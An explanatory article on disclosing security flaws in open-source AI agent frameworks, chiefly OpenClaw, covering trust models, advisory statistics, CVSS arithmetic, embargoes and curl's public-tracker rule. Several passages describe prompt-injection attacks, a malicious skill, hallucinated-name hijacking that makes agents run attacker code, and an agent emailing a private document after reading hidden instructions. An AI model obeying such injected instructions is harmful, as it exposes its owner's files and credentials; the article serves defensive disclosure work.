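# Disclosing vulnerabilities in open-source AI agent frameworks: private reports, deadlines, and how much detail to make public

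## What agent frameworks are and how vulnerability disclosure works

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, files, credentials and message channels so that it can act. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a request to run a command, open a file or send a message, which the framework carries out on somebody's computer. A security flaw in the framework can therefore give an outsider access to whatever the computer's owner has, including files, saved passwords and logged-in accounts.

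Vulnerability disclosure is the process of reporting a security flaw to the people who can fix it and eventually making it public. In open-source software, those people are the maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into each release. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and agrees with the maintainers on when to make it public, although some projects now accept public reports. The long-standing alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes the flaw and its technical details without waiting for a fix.

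The frameworks serve different users. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people install on their own machines and talk to over WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it had more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of relaunching under that name. LangChain is a toolkit for programmers, with a ready-made agent design and connectors to models and tools. Langflow is a visual editor, written in Python, that developers use to build AI applications. A flaw in LangChain or Langflow can end up in products whose users have never heard of either.

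### One request, from message to command

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw assistant asks it over Telegram which files are filling up a laptop. The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that handles one messaging service. The adapter checks whether the sender is on an allowlist (a list of permitted senders), identifies which conversation the message belongs to, and passes the message to the Gateway.

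OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the Gateway as a single long-running process that holds every messaging connection. The desktop app, the command line and any paired devices also connect to it. On an ordinary installation it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and most channels reply to a stranger's message with a pairing code instead of processing it, according to OpenClaw's *Security* page.

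The framework next builds the text that the model will see, a step that OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists as context assembly. This text combines a standing prompt, the conversation so far, some workspace files and any installed skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs. The framework sends the text to the model, which returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here, the tool is the shell and the argument is a command for listing large files. The framework checks that the arguments have the right form.

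Then it checks permission. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five settings. "Deny" blocks all commands on the host machine. "Allowlist" allows only listed commands, while "ask" asks a person about unlisted ones. "Auto" sends eligible unlisted commands to a reviewer, which can allow the command once, refuse it or refer it to a person. "Full" runs everything without ordinary prompts. It is the default on the Gateway's own machine and on nodes, which are paired devices where the Gateway can run commands. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this default as a deliberate choice for an assistant with one trusted owner.

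So on a default installation, the file-listing command simply runs. It has the owner's permissions and can reach the owner's documents, login keys and cloud tokens, unless the owner has turned on a sandbox, a container that isolates the command from the rest of the machine. The output goes back into the context. The model then either calls another tool or writes an answer, which the Gateway delivers to Telegram.

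### Where the flaws sit

Each hand-over on that path depends on a decision about whom or what to trust. A security advisory is a published notice of a flaw, the versions affected and the fix. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 security advisories on OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the system at fault.

| Part of the framework | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
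| Gateway | Authenticates and connects everything else | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | Receive messages, check senders | 119 | 25.3% |
| Approval rules | Decide whether a command may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's tool calls into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Confines commands | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add outside code and instructions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
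| Other | Host system, model provider, links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The Gateway also had the most serious flaws, 7 of them critical and 47 high. *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), an entry in the public open-source vulnerability database OSV, traces one of the high-severity flaws to the control page that the owner opens in a browser. The page took the Gateway's address from the web link, immediately connected to it and sent the stored access token. An attacker could therefore use a malicious link to collect the token and take control of the assistant. Closing the Gateway to the outside network did not prevent this, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection.

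OpenClaw supported fifteen messaging platforms, and the channel adapter for each had its own code for recognising a sender. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake, in which an adapter accepted a display name or username as proof of identity. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone could pass the identity check by taking a permitted user's name. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen vulnerabilities.

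Approval rules fail for another reason. The check tries to work out which program will run from the text of a command, but a shell lets the same command be written in many ways. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* records a simple case from the Mac version, where an allowlist entry for "echo" matched any program of that name, including a different one in the current folder.

Plugins run inside the Gateway process, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells owners to treat them as trusted code. A skill can do harm even if it contains no code. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill on the public registry, ostensibly for looking up share prices, whose instructions told the user to first install a "required" utility that was actually malware. No approval rule applied because the user ran the utility.

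Attackers can also exploit the text that an agent's model reads. Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model treats as instructions. A web page, an email or a log file can carry it, so it threatens even an assistant that only its owner can message, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out. Stronger models resist it better. In a 2026 contest of 272,000 attacks that OpenClaw cites, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers who adapt to a particular defence have achieved success rates above 80%. Prompt injection has no permanent fix comparable to a patch for a flaw in the Gateway.

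The 11 advisories in the table understate that risk. OpenClaw doesn't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it bypasses a permission or a sandbox, so it closes reports of prompt injection alone without issuing advisories. The counts also depend on where researchers looked. Approval rules ranked first in February but had dropped to third by April.

### The stages of disclosure

Vulnerability disclosure has seven stages: discovery, report, triage, fix, release, advisory and publication of details. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes the *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* for maintainers and the *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* for people who find flaws.

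Someone who finds a vulnerability can keep quiet, sell the information, publish it immediately or report it to the project. Publishing immediately leaves users with a "zero-day", a flaw that is public before a fix exists. A finder who tells the project is called a reporter, and can be a person, a company or an AI-assisted team. Keeping quiet does not guarantee safety because of rediscovery, in which another party, possibly a criminal, independently finds the same flaw.

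Reporters send the report to the maintainers by the route given in the project's security policy, which defines what counts as a vulnerability and how to report it. The policy is often in a file named SECURITY.md. In its brief instructions, the OpenClaw project gives an email address, asks reporters not to post publicly until a fix exists, and promises credit. A good report lets the maintainers reproduce the problem, so it often includes a proof of concept, meaning code or steps that show a flaw can be exploited. OpenSSF advises reporters not to send the proof of concept until a secure channel is in place. It also reminds them that most open-source projects are maintained by one or two people, many of them unpaid.

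The report begins an embargo, during which those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret. Many reporters set a disclosure deadline, the number of days after which they will publish even if the flaw has not been fixed. OpenSSF describes 90 days as the longest default in common use, though deadlines are now getting shorter. If a reporter cannot find the maintainers, or the flaw affects many projects at once, the reporter can turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between reporters and maintainers. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts while designing a common reporting form for AI flaws. They report in *FLARE-AI* that security specialists know CERT/CC well, but AI researchers are much less familiar with it.

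Triage means sorting incoming reports into real, invalid, duplicate and urgent. OpenSSF asks maintainers to acknowledge a report within a day or two, then decide whether the behaviour is intended, an ordinary bug, a feature request or a vulnerability. To count as a vulnerability, it must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. For an agent framework, the decision often depends on the project's trust model, which states which people, inputs and components the project assumes are trustworthy. If the trust model treats the owner as trusted, a way for the owner to run commands is a feature. Longpre and colleagues use the broader term "flaw" for anything that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, and keep "incident" for an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred.

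Triage also gives the flaw a severity. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium (GitHub writes "moderate"), 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. Whoever scores the flaw answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into numbers. The malicious-link flaw in OpenClaw scored 8.8, and the arithmetic goes like this:

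- Impact covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three were high, worth 0.56 each, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87.
- Exploitability covers how hard the attack is. This one worked over the network (0.85), was not complicated (0.77), needed no account (0.85) and needed the victim to click (0.62), so the figure is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84.
- The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

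If the attack did not require a click, the last factor would be 0.85 and the score would be 9.8, which is critical instead of high. The score is only as reliable as the answers used to calculate it, however exact it looks. The "echo" flaw scores 7.8 (high) under version 3 and 5.1 (medium) under version 4, partly because the formula changed and partly because the flaw's effects were judged quite differently. The version 3 entry records a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while the version 4 entry records only a low loss of integrity.

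The maintainers write the fix in private, because an attacker who sees a security patch being tested can work out what it repairs. This means fewer people review the change, and OpenSSF notes that the private copies GitHub provides for this work do not run a project's automated tests. Meanwhile, the maintainers or the reporter can request a CVE number, an identifier from the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. Organisations with authority over particular software assign the numbers, and MITRE, the non-profit that administers the programme, assigns them for open-source projects that have no better option.

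Releasing a fixed version makes it available to everyone, including attackers. Each user is then at risk until they install it, a period called the patch gap. OpenSSF suggests releasing early in the week, so that people are at work to install the update. If large providers run the software for others, a project may warn them under embargo before the release. OpenSSF thinks this is unnecessary for most projects, since every extra person who knows about the vulnerability could leak it.

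The advisory normally comes out with the release. If it is published through GitHub, it gets an identifier from GitHub's own advisory system (GHSA), so a single flaw often has two identifiers. The malicious-link flaw, for example, is both GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq and CVE-2026-25253. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that MITRE published the CVE record on 1 February 2026 and that GitHub's reviewed entry followed a day later. It lists every version up to 2026.1.28 as affected and 2026.1.29 as fixed. Mistakes also happen at this stage. OSV's *GHSA-8mr2-f9wf-hcfq* (2026), a low-severity notice about an OpenClaw access token, stayed up for three days in March before GitHub withdrew it as a duplicate.

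In the last stage, the reporter publishes an explanation of how the flaw works, which may include the proof of concept. This can happen on the same day as the advisory or later. Limited disclosure withholds some of the information, usually the proof of concept. OpenSSF expects this delay to provide a few days' advantage at most, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

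### From secrecy to coordination

In the 1980s, a person who found a flaw could report it privately to the vendor, but vendors often did nothing. In November 1988 the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet, and the US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding CERT/CC. The centre passed vulnerability reports to vendors and issued advisories, usually once a fix existed and with few technical details. Critics complained that it was slow and that its advisories gave too little detail for administrators to test their own systems.

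Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993 for people who wanted full public disclosure. Subscribers posted the details of flaws, often with working exploit code. They argued that attackers already traded this information and that only publicity made vendors act. This pressure worked, but it also gave every attacker on the list the exploit on the same day as the defenders. In 2000, CERT/CC moved some way towards publication by adopting a rule that it would disclose flaws 45 days after they were reported, even if there was no patch.

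Vendors objected to the publication of exploit code, which Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed for worms such as Code Red in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). The following year, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a compromise in a draft internet standard, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which set duties for both vendors and reporters. Also in 2002, researchers who thought Bugtraq had grown too tame founded another mailing list, Full-Disclosure.

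The term "responsible disclosure" implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, however long the vendor had failed to act on the report. Microsoft dropped it in 2010 in favour of "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". OpenSSF also prefers the newer term, reasoning that reporters have their own interests and a project has to reach an agreement with them. Deadlines remained part of the practice under the new name. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014, and OpenSSF still defends deadlines by pointing to suppliers who left their users exposed when they had none.

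## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability

If a stranger can make a photo viewer run a command, the photo viewer clearly has a vulnerability. An agent framework is meant to run commands, so the same demonstration proves much less. An OpenClaw maintainer, describing the reports the project had received by the end of April 2026, gives examples of arguments that failed, including "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, the running of an attacker's programs on someone else's machine), "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things". The project had closed more than half of its reports as invalid.

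A reporter has to show that someone gained a power that the project's maintainers had promised, in its trust model, to withhold from them. Suppose a colleague messages a shared assistant and gets it to delete a folder. This is a serious vulnerability if the framework's maintainers promise to isolate users from one another, but it is expected behaviour on OpenClaw, because everyone who can message an assistant there shares its powers.

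### OpenClaw's scope rules

OpenClaw publishes its current rules as the *Security trust model* on its documentation site. The March 2026 version of its *Security Policy* (SECURITY.md) lists more exclusions.

Under OpenClaw's rules, each Gateway is a single zone of trust. It serves one owner or a team whose members trust each other, and anyone who logs in to it or can edit its configuration files counts as a trusted operator. A session identifier only determines which conversation a message joins, and knowing one is not meant to prove anything about the sender. OpenClaw considers it normal for one employee to read another's chats on a shared Gateway. By default, any agent running outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the same Gateway. People who do not trust each other need separate Gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate system accounts.

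Because plugins count as trusted code, a report that a plugin read a file or ran a command will be rejected unless it also shows that the plugin loaded without permission or bypassed a restriction.

OpenClaw assumes that outside content can manipulate the model, so it relies for security on authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and command approvals rather than on the model. Prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only when it bypasses one of these controls. OpenClaw treats command approvals as a security boundary against a manipulated model, so a command that gets past an allowlist can lead to an advisory. Approvals don't protect against another operator, because between operators OpenClaw regards them only as a guard against the owner's own accidents.

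The March policy also excludes "Public Internet Exposure", any other use that the documentation advises against, and any option with "dangerous" in its name that the owner has switched on. OpenClaw designed its web interface for local use and did not harden it for the open internet. The exclusion clearly covers an owner who puts a Gateway online without protection, but it is less clear whether it covers a flaw in the login itself that an attacker can reach only on an exposed Gateway. Exposure is not always deliberate, because OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default. OpenClaw acknowledges this and advises owners to add authentication.

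These rules also affect how OpenClaw responds to research. In February 2026, *Agents of Chaos* described how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused some serious failures. OpenClaw objected that the researchers had disabled guardrails, allowed broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The complaint about disabled guardrails is reasonable, but a default installation also has no sandbox and runs commands on the host without requiring approval.

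### What AI companies accept

Few projects explain their exclusions at such length. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from the research firm Gartner's product lists. They looked for each company's policy in security.txt files (a standard place for websites to list security contacts), on bug bounty platforms (services companies use to pay for reports) and with search engines.

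They found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies, or 36%. A few of those may have a channel that the searches missed, but a reporter would probably miss it too. Data science and machine learning platforms lacked a channel most often, at 68%, compared with 8% of companies that supply models.

Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers extracted 140 mentions of specific flaws from these policies and recorded whether the company accepted or excluded each one. The table gives some of the results. Model extraction means copying a model by querying it, jailbreaking means using prompts to get a model to break its safety rules, and hallucination means generating made-up information.

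| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Ten of the fourteen policies accepted prompt injection, more than OpenClaw's rules might suggest. But fourteen is a small number, and most of the 264 companies had no stated position. Piao and colleagues also studied what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a policy that did not mention AI flaws, but the company had patched one in which prompt injection let an attacker run code.

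Companies were most willing to accept flaws described as a breach of some protection, such as unauthorised access to another customer's data, and less willing to accept those described by a technique, such as a jailbreak, or by an undesirable output. The wording of a report may therefore affect whether it is accepted. A reporter who can truthfully write "this gave me another user's files" should put that first and mention the jailbreak afterwards.

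Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable security impact as a reason for exclusion, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said it was hard to reproduce. Only two argued that they could not patch the problem, although that argument dominates the debate about prompt injection.

### Which flaws get advisories

OpenClaw's advisories show how its rules work in practice. Suwansathit and colleagues divided the 470 advisories in their study into three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February 2026, 150 followed in the rest of that month, and 247 more appeared between March and 15 April. They also examined the code changes behind representative cases.

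The advisories mainly concern the Gateway and the channel adapters. Only 2.3% concern the model's context, nearly the same share as in February (2.6%). OpenClaw has published many more advisories since, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 by 15 May.

Most of the advisories about the model's context concern how the framework's code handled outside text. In one, OpenClaw put information about a Slack channel into the system prompt, which holds the model's instructions. In others, it copied log headers or parts of file paths into the context without allowing for the possibility that an attacker had written them. In another, it stored messages between agents as if a user had typed them, and the maintainers fixed this by labelling each message with its origin.

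Each of these flaws could be fixed by changing a specific line of code, and the fix appeared in a specific version. Advisories are built around that information, so they suit a faulty login check much better than a model's general tendency to treat its input as reliable. The 2.3% figure measures how often OpenClaw found a repairable flaw in how it assembled the context, not how often web pages and emails mislead its agents.

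An audit without OpenClaw's exclusions gives a very different ranking. *ACaM* (2026) describes an automated search for vulnerabilities in a set of AI agents. The most common type of verified finding was prompt injection through outside content. The comparison is rough because the audit covered different agents and counted paths to an attack instead of published advisories. The tool also raised many false alarms about injection, mostly because it assumed outsiders could write to an agent's internal files. Even so, scope rules probably explain a good part of the difference.

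Badly configured installations also go uncounted. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what OpenClaw users report in public. The researchers used two language models to narrow more than 25,000 Reddit posts to 1,218 candidates, which they checked by hand. That left 162 posts about concrete security concerns, to which they added 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. One Reddit post described a single installation with an exposed Gateway, a disabled sandbox, passwords stored in plain text and inadequate logs. Hardly any of these problems would qualify for an advisory, though the user would still need to fix them. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the reported problems, so their numbers measure concern more than confirmed vulnerability.

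*ASTELD* (2026) repeats outside estimates that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations are reachable from the internet, and that over 15,000 of them are directly exploitable by known methods of running code remotely. The flaws behind those methods may well have advisories, but the advisory count doesn't measure how many people remain exposed to each flaw.

### Whether prompt injection should count

The usual argument for excluding prompt injection is that maintainers cannot patch it. Databases once had a similar problem, because they would execute commands that attackers typed into a form. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's input separately. *ACaM* points out that a prompt has no such separation, because the model receives instructions and data as one text.

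Better filters may not solve this. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that many attacks work by changing the apparent situation so that a harmful action looks appropriate. The message doesn't have to contain anything like "ignore your instructions". Detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on such attacks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Accepting every example of a web page misleading a model as a vulnerability would also bury the reports that maintainers can act on, because AI tools can produce such examples almost without limit. Maintainers already know that this can happen and learn little from one more example. A written exclusion helps even when an AI finds the bug. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an AI scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that found a bug requiring the user to supply a malicious configuration.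 The AI noted that the project's policy excluded such bugs and filed it as an ordinary quality problem. The scan produced less noise than similar scans of projects without a written policy.

One argument against excluding attacks that manipulate the model is that the user loses the same files whether the attacker used a login flaw or a persuasive email. The framework also has considerable control over the damage, so the project shares responsibility even when the model is what was manipulated. OpenClaw recommends running risky tools in a sandbox, keeping passwords where the agent cannot reach them, and giving untrusted material to a separate agent that can only read and summarise. It also wraps outside content in warning markers and removes text that could be mistaken for the markers separating a user's turn from the model's.

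OpenClaw's defaults make its exclusion harder to defend. By default there is no sandbox or approval prompt, so an injected command can reach the owner's documents without crossing any boundary that OpenClaw recognises. By this reasoning, a project could reduce the number of findings that count as vulnerabilities by shipping with fewer protections.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shows how a problem involving several companies can end up being no company's responsibility. When a user asks an agent to fetch a code repository or install a skill, the model often gets the name wrong. An attacker can predict the wrong name, register it first and put malicious instructions there. The researchers asked OpenClaw to install one popular skill 40 times, using four different models. It never installed the right one, and 38 attempts produced the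 same wrong name. In tests on the researchers' own machine, OpenClaw ran the attacker's code in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the model.

They reported this to the companies and projects involved. Google filed a bug for its product team to assess, and the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, said they would consider warnings or other guardrails. Others turned it down:

- GitHub replied that creating a repository under an available name is expected behaviour.
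- Cursor's bounty programme excluded prompt injection, including requests to fetch an untrusted repository.
- OpenAI excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses.
- Anthropic replied that the report concerned hallucination in other companies' products, and referred the researchers to a separate address for model behaviour.
- OpenClaw closed the report because a trusted operator had installed the skill.

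OpenClaw's reason seems weak to me as an application of its own trust model, because the owner had asked for a different skill.

Spira and colleagues also traced the mistake to the assistant's written instructions for installing skills, which are editable. Requiring an agent to search for the name before fetching anything greatly reduced the error.

A sensible rule would separate the model's mistakes from problems in the framework's design. Maintainers can reasonably decline to issue an advisory for every web page that fools a model. That reasoning does not apply to an installer that accepts a guessed name, or to a default that gives a fooled model access to the whole machine, because maintainers can change both. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track how often the problems they exclude occur.

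### Three invented findings

Suppose a reporter discovers that OpenClaw's web-fetching tool includes the Gateway's access token in requests to an outside site. This is the easiest of the three cases. The reporter must show that the token reaches a site the attacker controls, that it still works, and that the attacker needed no earlier access to the Gateway. It also matters whose token it is, because the March policy excludes leaked credentials for other services unless the reporter can show an effect on OpenClaw itself. With that evidence, the report belongs in the framework's private security channel.

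GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a real flaw of this kind. The model could choose an address on the local machine, and OpenClaw would send the Gateway's credentials there. The flaw scored 5.5, compared with 8.8 for the malicious link described earlier, because an attacker already needed some access to the machine and the scorer recorded only a loss of confidentiality.

In the second case, an assistant reads a web page with hidden instructions and emails a private document to a stranger. The harm is obvious, but OpenClaw will close a report that shows only this. The reporter should assume the model always obeys the attacker, then ask which protection should have stopped the email. The framework failed if the owner had blocked email and the message went out anyway, but no protection failed if the owner had allowed the assistant to send any email without asking.

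OpenClaw has accepted reports that pass this test. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) records a high-severity flaw in the guard meant to stop a model from changing the Gateway's saved settings. Only the owner's agent could reach the faulty code, but OpenClaw treated the flaw as a vulnerability because the project does not trust the model. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) records a medium-severity bypass of a similar guard.

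If a report shows that one of the framework's protections failed, the reporter sends it privately to the maintainers. If only the model misbehaved, the reporter can try the model company's channel for such problems, if there is one. They can also propose the scenario for OpenClaw's public threat model, a catalogue of possible attacks. OpenClaw invites such proposals in *Contributing Threat Model* but directs reports of live vulnerabilities to the private channel. If a report is refused, the reporter can still publish the finding or approach a coordinator.

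The third finding is a plugin that runs commands and reads the owner's files. On OpenClaw, any installed plugin can do this, so the reporter must show a fault in how the plugin was installed or loaded, or show that it bypassed a restriction. For example, the framework might load a plugin that the owner never enabled, or a crafted plugin package might write files outside its own folder during installation. Suwansathit and colleagues mention a critical advisory for a flaw of the second kind. Reports of such faults belong with the framework's maintainers.

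If the plugin has an accidental bug that lets outsiders run commands through it, the report should go to its maintainer. If its author built it to steal data, the urgent task is to get it removed from wherever people download it. For ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, the March policy directs reports to the registry's own repository. The people who handle them are busy. In about a month, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, around 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged.

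## Whether to report in private or in public

A reporter who has confirmed a vulnerability can report it privately to the maintainers or publicly. For years nearly every project wanted even trivial flaws reported privately. In 2026 two of the most widely used open-source projects moved away from that rule. In May the Linux kernel developers began treating bugs found with AI as public, and in October the curl project moved its less serious vulnerabilities to a public tracker.

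### The case for a private report

A private report lets maintainers release a fix before attackers know about the flaw, whereas after a public report attackers can start work immediately, while users have no fix to install. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language, that could expose files outside the folder a server was meant to share. Minutes after the proposed fix appeared in public, Madhavapeddy's own web server logged probes for exactly that flaw.

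Early publicity harms users more when the software holds their credentials. For example, closing the Gateway to outsiders did not protect against OpenClaw's malicious-link flaw. Owners who knew about the flaw could have avoided the control page or shut the assistant down until a fix came out, but publicity only reaches owners who follow the project's bug tracker, and attackers have more reason to read it than most owners do.

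Maintainers can also get outside help testing a fix while it is still secret. OpenSSF points out that distributors who receive a patch under embargo can try it on many kinds of systems and report problems before the release.

The other argument for private reports is that handling a flaw well depends on trust. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), Emily Fox, writing for Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, argues that however fast AI finds flaws and creates exploits, disclosure still needs a process run by people who trust each other. "Vulnpocalypse" is a nickname for the flood of flaws that AI tools now find. A Spanish article with the same title, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), adds that after a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm it, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and tell operators how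 to protect themselves, and that they can't coordinate this work without trusting one another.

*Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a case in which a company broke an embargo. Semgrep, the security company where Space Rogue works, had advance notice of a serious vulnerability. Another company disclosed the vulnerability in a blog post about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. The embargo still did some good, because Semgrep had already added protections to its product and written notices to customers.

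Embargoes break in other ways too. Red Hat's *Beyond automation* describes two cases from 2026. The researchers behind Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, told the kernel's developers but not the companies that ship Linux to customers. After someone leaked the details of a related flaw, Dirty Frag, its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had to disclose it before patches were ready. In October, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026), Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative apparently sent several unpatched flaws, including two that scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, to the kernel's public mailing list instead of the private one.

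*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) argues that people have been breaking embargoes for a long time. It also explains that some flaws seem to need an embargo because, if two vendors share a flaw and one releases a fix first, anyone who studies that fix can attack the other vendor's customers. Most broken embargoes involve software with many downstream vendors. A flaw in a single agent framework may need only the reporter and a couple of maintainers to keep quiet, which is much easier, though one of them could still email the details to the wrong address.

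An embargo serves no purpose once the flaw has leaked. According to Red Hat's *Security embargoes*, the company discloses a flaw immediately once the information is out. OpenSSF likewise sees no advantage in secrecy when attackers are already widely exploiting a known flaw, and suggests developing the fix in public, where more people can help.

### The case for public reports

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Go, Google's programming language, taught new members that they owed vulnerability reporters a prompt reply and credit. Open-source maintainers may ignore ordinary bug reports, but the team had this obligation because reporters were offering knowledge that few people had and keeping it confidential while the team worked on a fix.

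Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that this bargain no longer makes sense. Language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and both maintainers and attackers can run them, so an attacker doesn't need a report to learn about a flaw. The scarce resource is the time to work out which suspected flaws are real, and a stranger's report saves little of it because the maintainers still have to check the report.

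Madhavapeddy's AI agents could find the cohttp exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, which partly supports this. A careful attacker could have done the same and used the exploit well before the public patch. But the agents did start with a hint, and a detailed public report would give attackers a much better hint than a rumour would.

Valsorda's argument better supports spending less time on incoming reports than making them public. He thinks attackers probably have the same difficulty as maintainers in sorting real flaws from false alarms. If so, publishing a report that the maintainers have confirmed saves attackers that work. His own recommendations are about triage, rapid fixes and prevention. He was uneasy even about spending less time on reports. A few days earlier he had argued that curl's month-long suspension of vulnerability reports went too far, yet he could not show that answering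 reports was the best way to protect users.

In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) bases his argument on the work that embargoes create for maintainers. Maintainers have to remember who knows what about each flaw, and they lose the project's automated tests and community review because the fix has to stay out of the public code repository. Bressers thinks most embargoes leak because somebody forgets one of the many steps. Large companies employ whole teams for this work and still get it wrong, while open-source volunteers do it on nights and weekends, by his account a hundred times a month.

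That number is plausible for an agent framework. OpenClaw's maintainers published about six advisories a day in early 2026. Running a separate embargo for each flaw would take several people working full time.

Reporting a flaw publicly removes the secrecy but leaves most of the work, because someone still has to confirm the flaw and fix it. Bressers also expects companies that need to pass security audits to demand immediate fixes for anything on a public list. A directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already recommends patching according to actual risk instead of general severity, but he expects many company policies to take years to catch up. He advises volunteers to refuse demands for immediate fixes, since open-source licences supply the software "as is". This is a fair answer to a large company, but it does less for a person whose assistant is open to attack until the flaw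 is fixed.

Bressers calls his predictions speculation and concedes that a critical vulnerability left in a public tracker for months might help attackers. He is defending curl's rule for minor flaws, and the workload argument applies well to that rule. A project with very few severe flaws has time to run an embargo for each of them.

A public report may also lead to a better fix. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* (pre-November 2026 version) warns that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and has limited means of testing. In OpenClaw, the same identity-check mistake recurred across channel adapters. If the first report had been public, outside reviewers might have checked the other adapters immediately, but so might attackers.

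### curl's rule for minor vulnerabilities

Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, have handled vulnerabilities in public or in private depending on their severity. They rate severity on four levels and refuse to use CVSS scores, which they consider unreliable.

| Severity | What it means for curl | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Very hard or unlikely to exploit, for example because it needs rare options or exact timing | Public tracker on GitHub |
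| Medium | Easier to exploit than a low flaw, but usually needs something else to go wrong before it becomes serious | Public tracker on GitHub |
| High | Serious by itself, with real-world impact, and not hard to exploit | Private, on the HackerOne reporting service |
| Critical | Lets a remote attacker without an account easily take over a common system, with no action by the user | Private, on HackerOne |

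A reporter who is unsure how severe a flaw is can start on HackerOne. If curl's security team decides that it is low or medium, the team asks the reporter to file it again on GitHub, then closes and publishes the original report. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that more than 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below high severity. The same figure appears in an earlier post announcing the rule.

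On curl's GitHub, a maintainer first labels the report as awaiting assessment, and anyone can comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The label then changes to none, low or medium, and people who disagree can argue for a different one. The maintainers merge the fix as soon as it works. They draft the advisory in public, but wait until the next release to send the full record to the CVE database, where other security tools pick it up. So for perhaps several weeks, anyone who looks at curl's repositories can see the flaw, but most users will not have heard of it.

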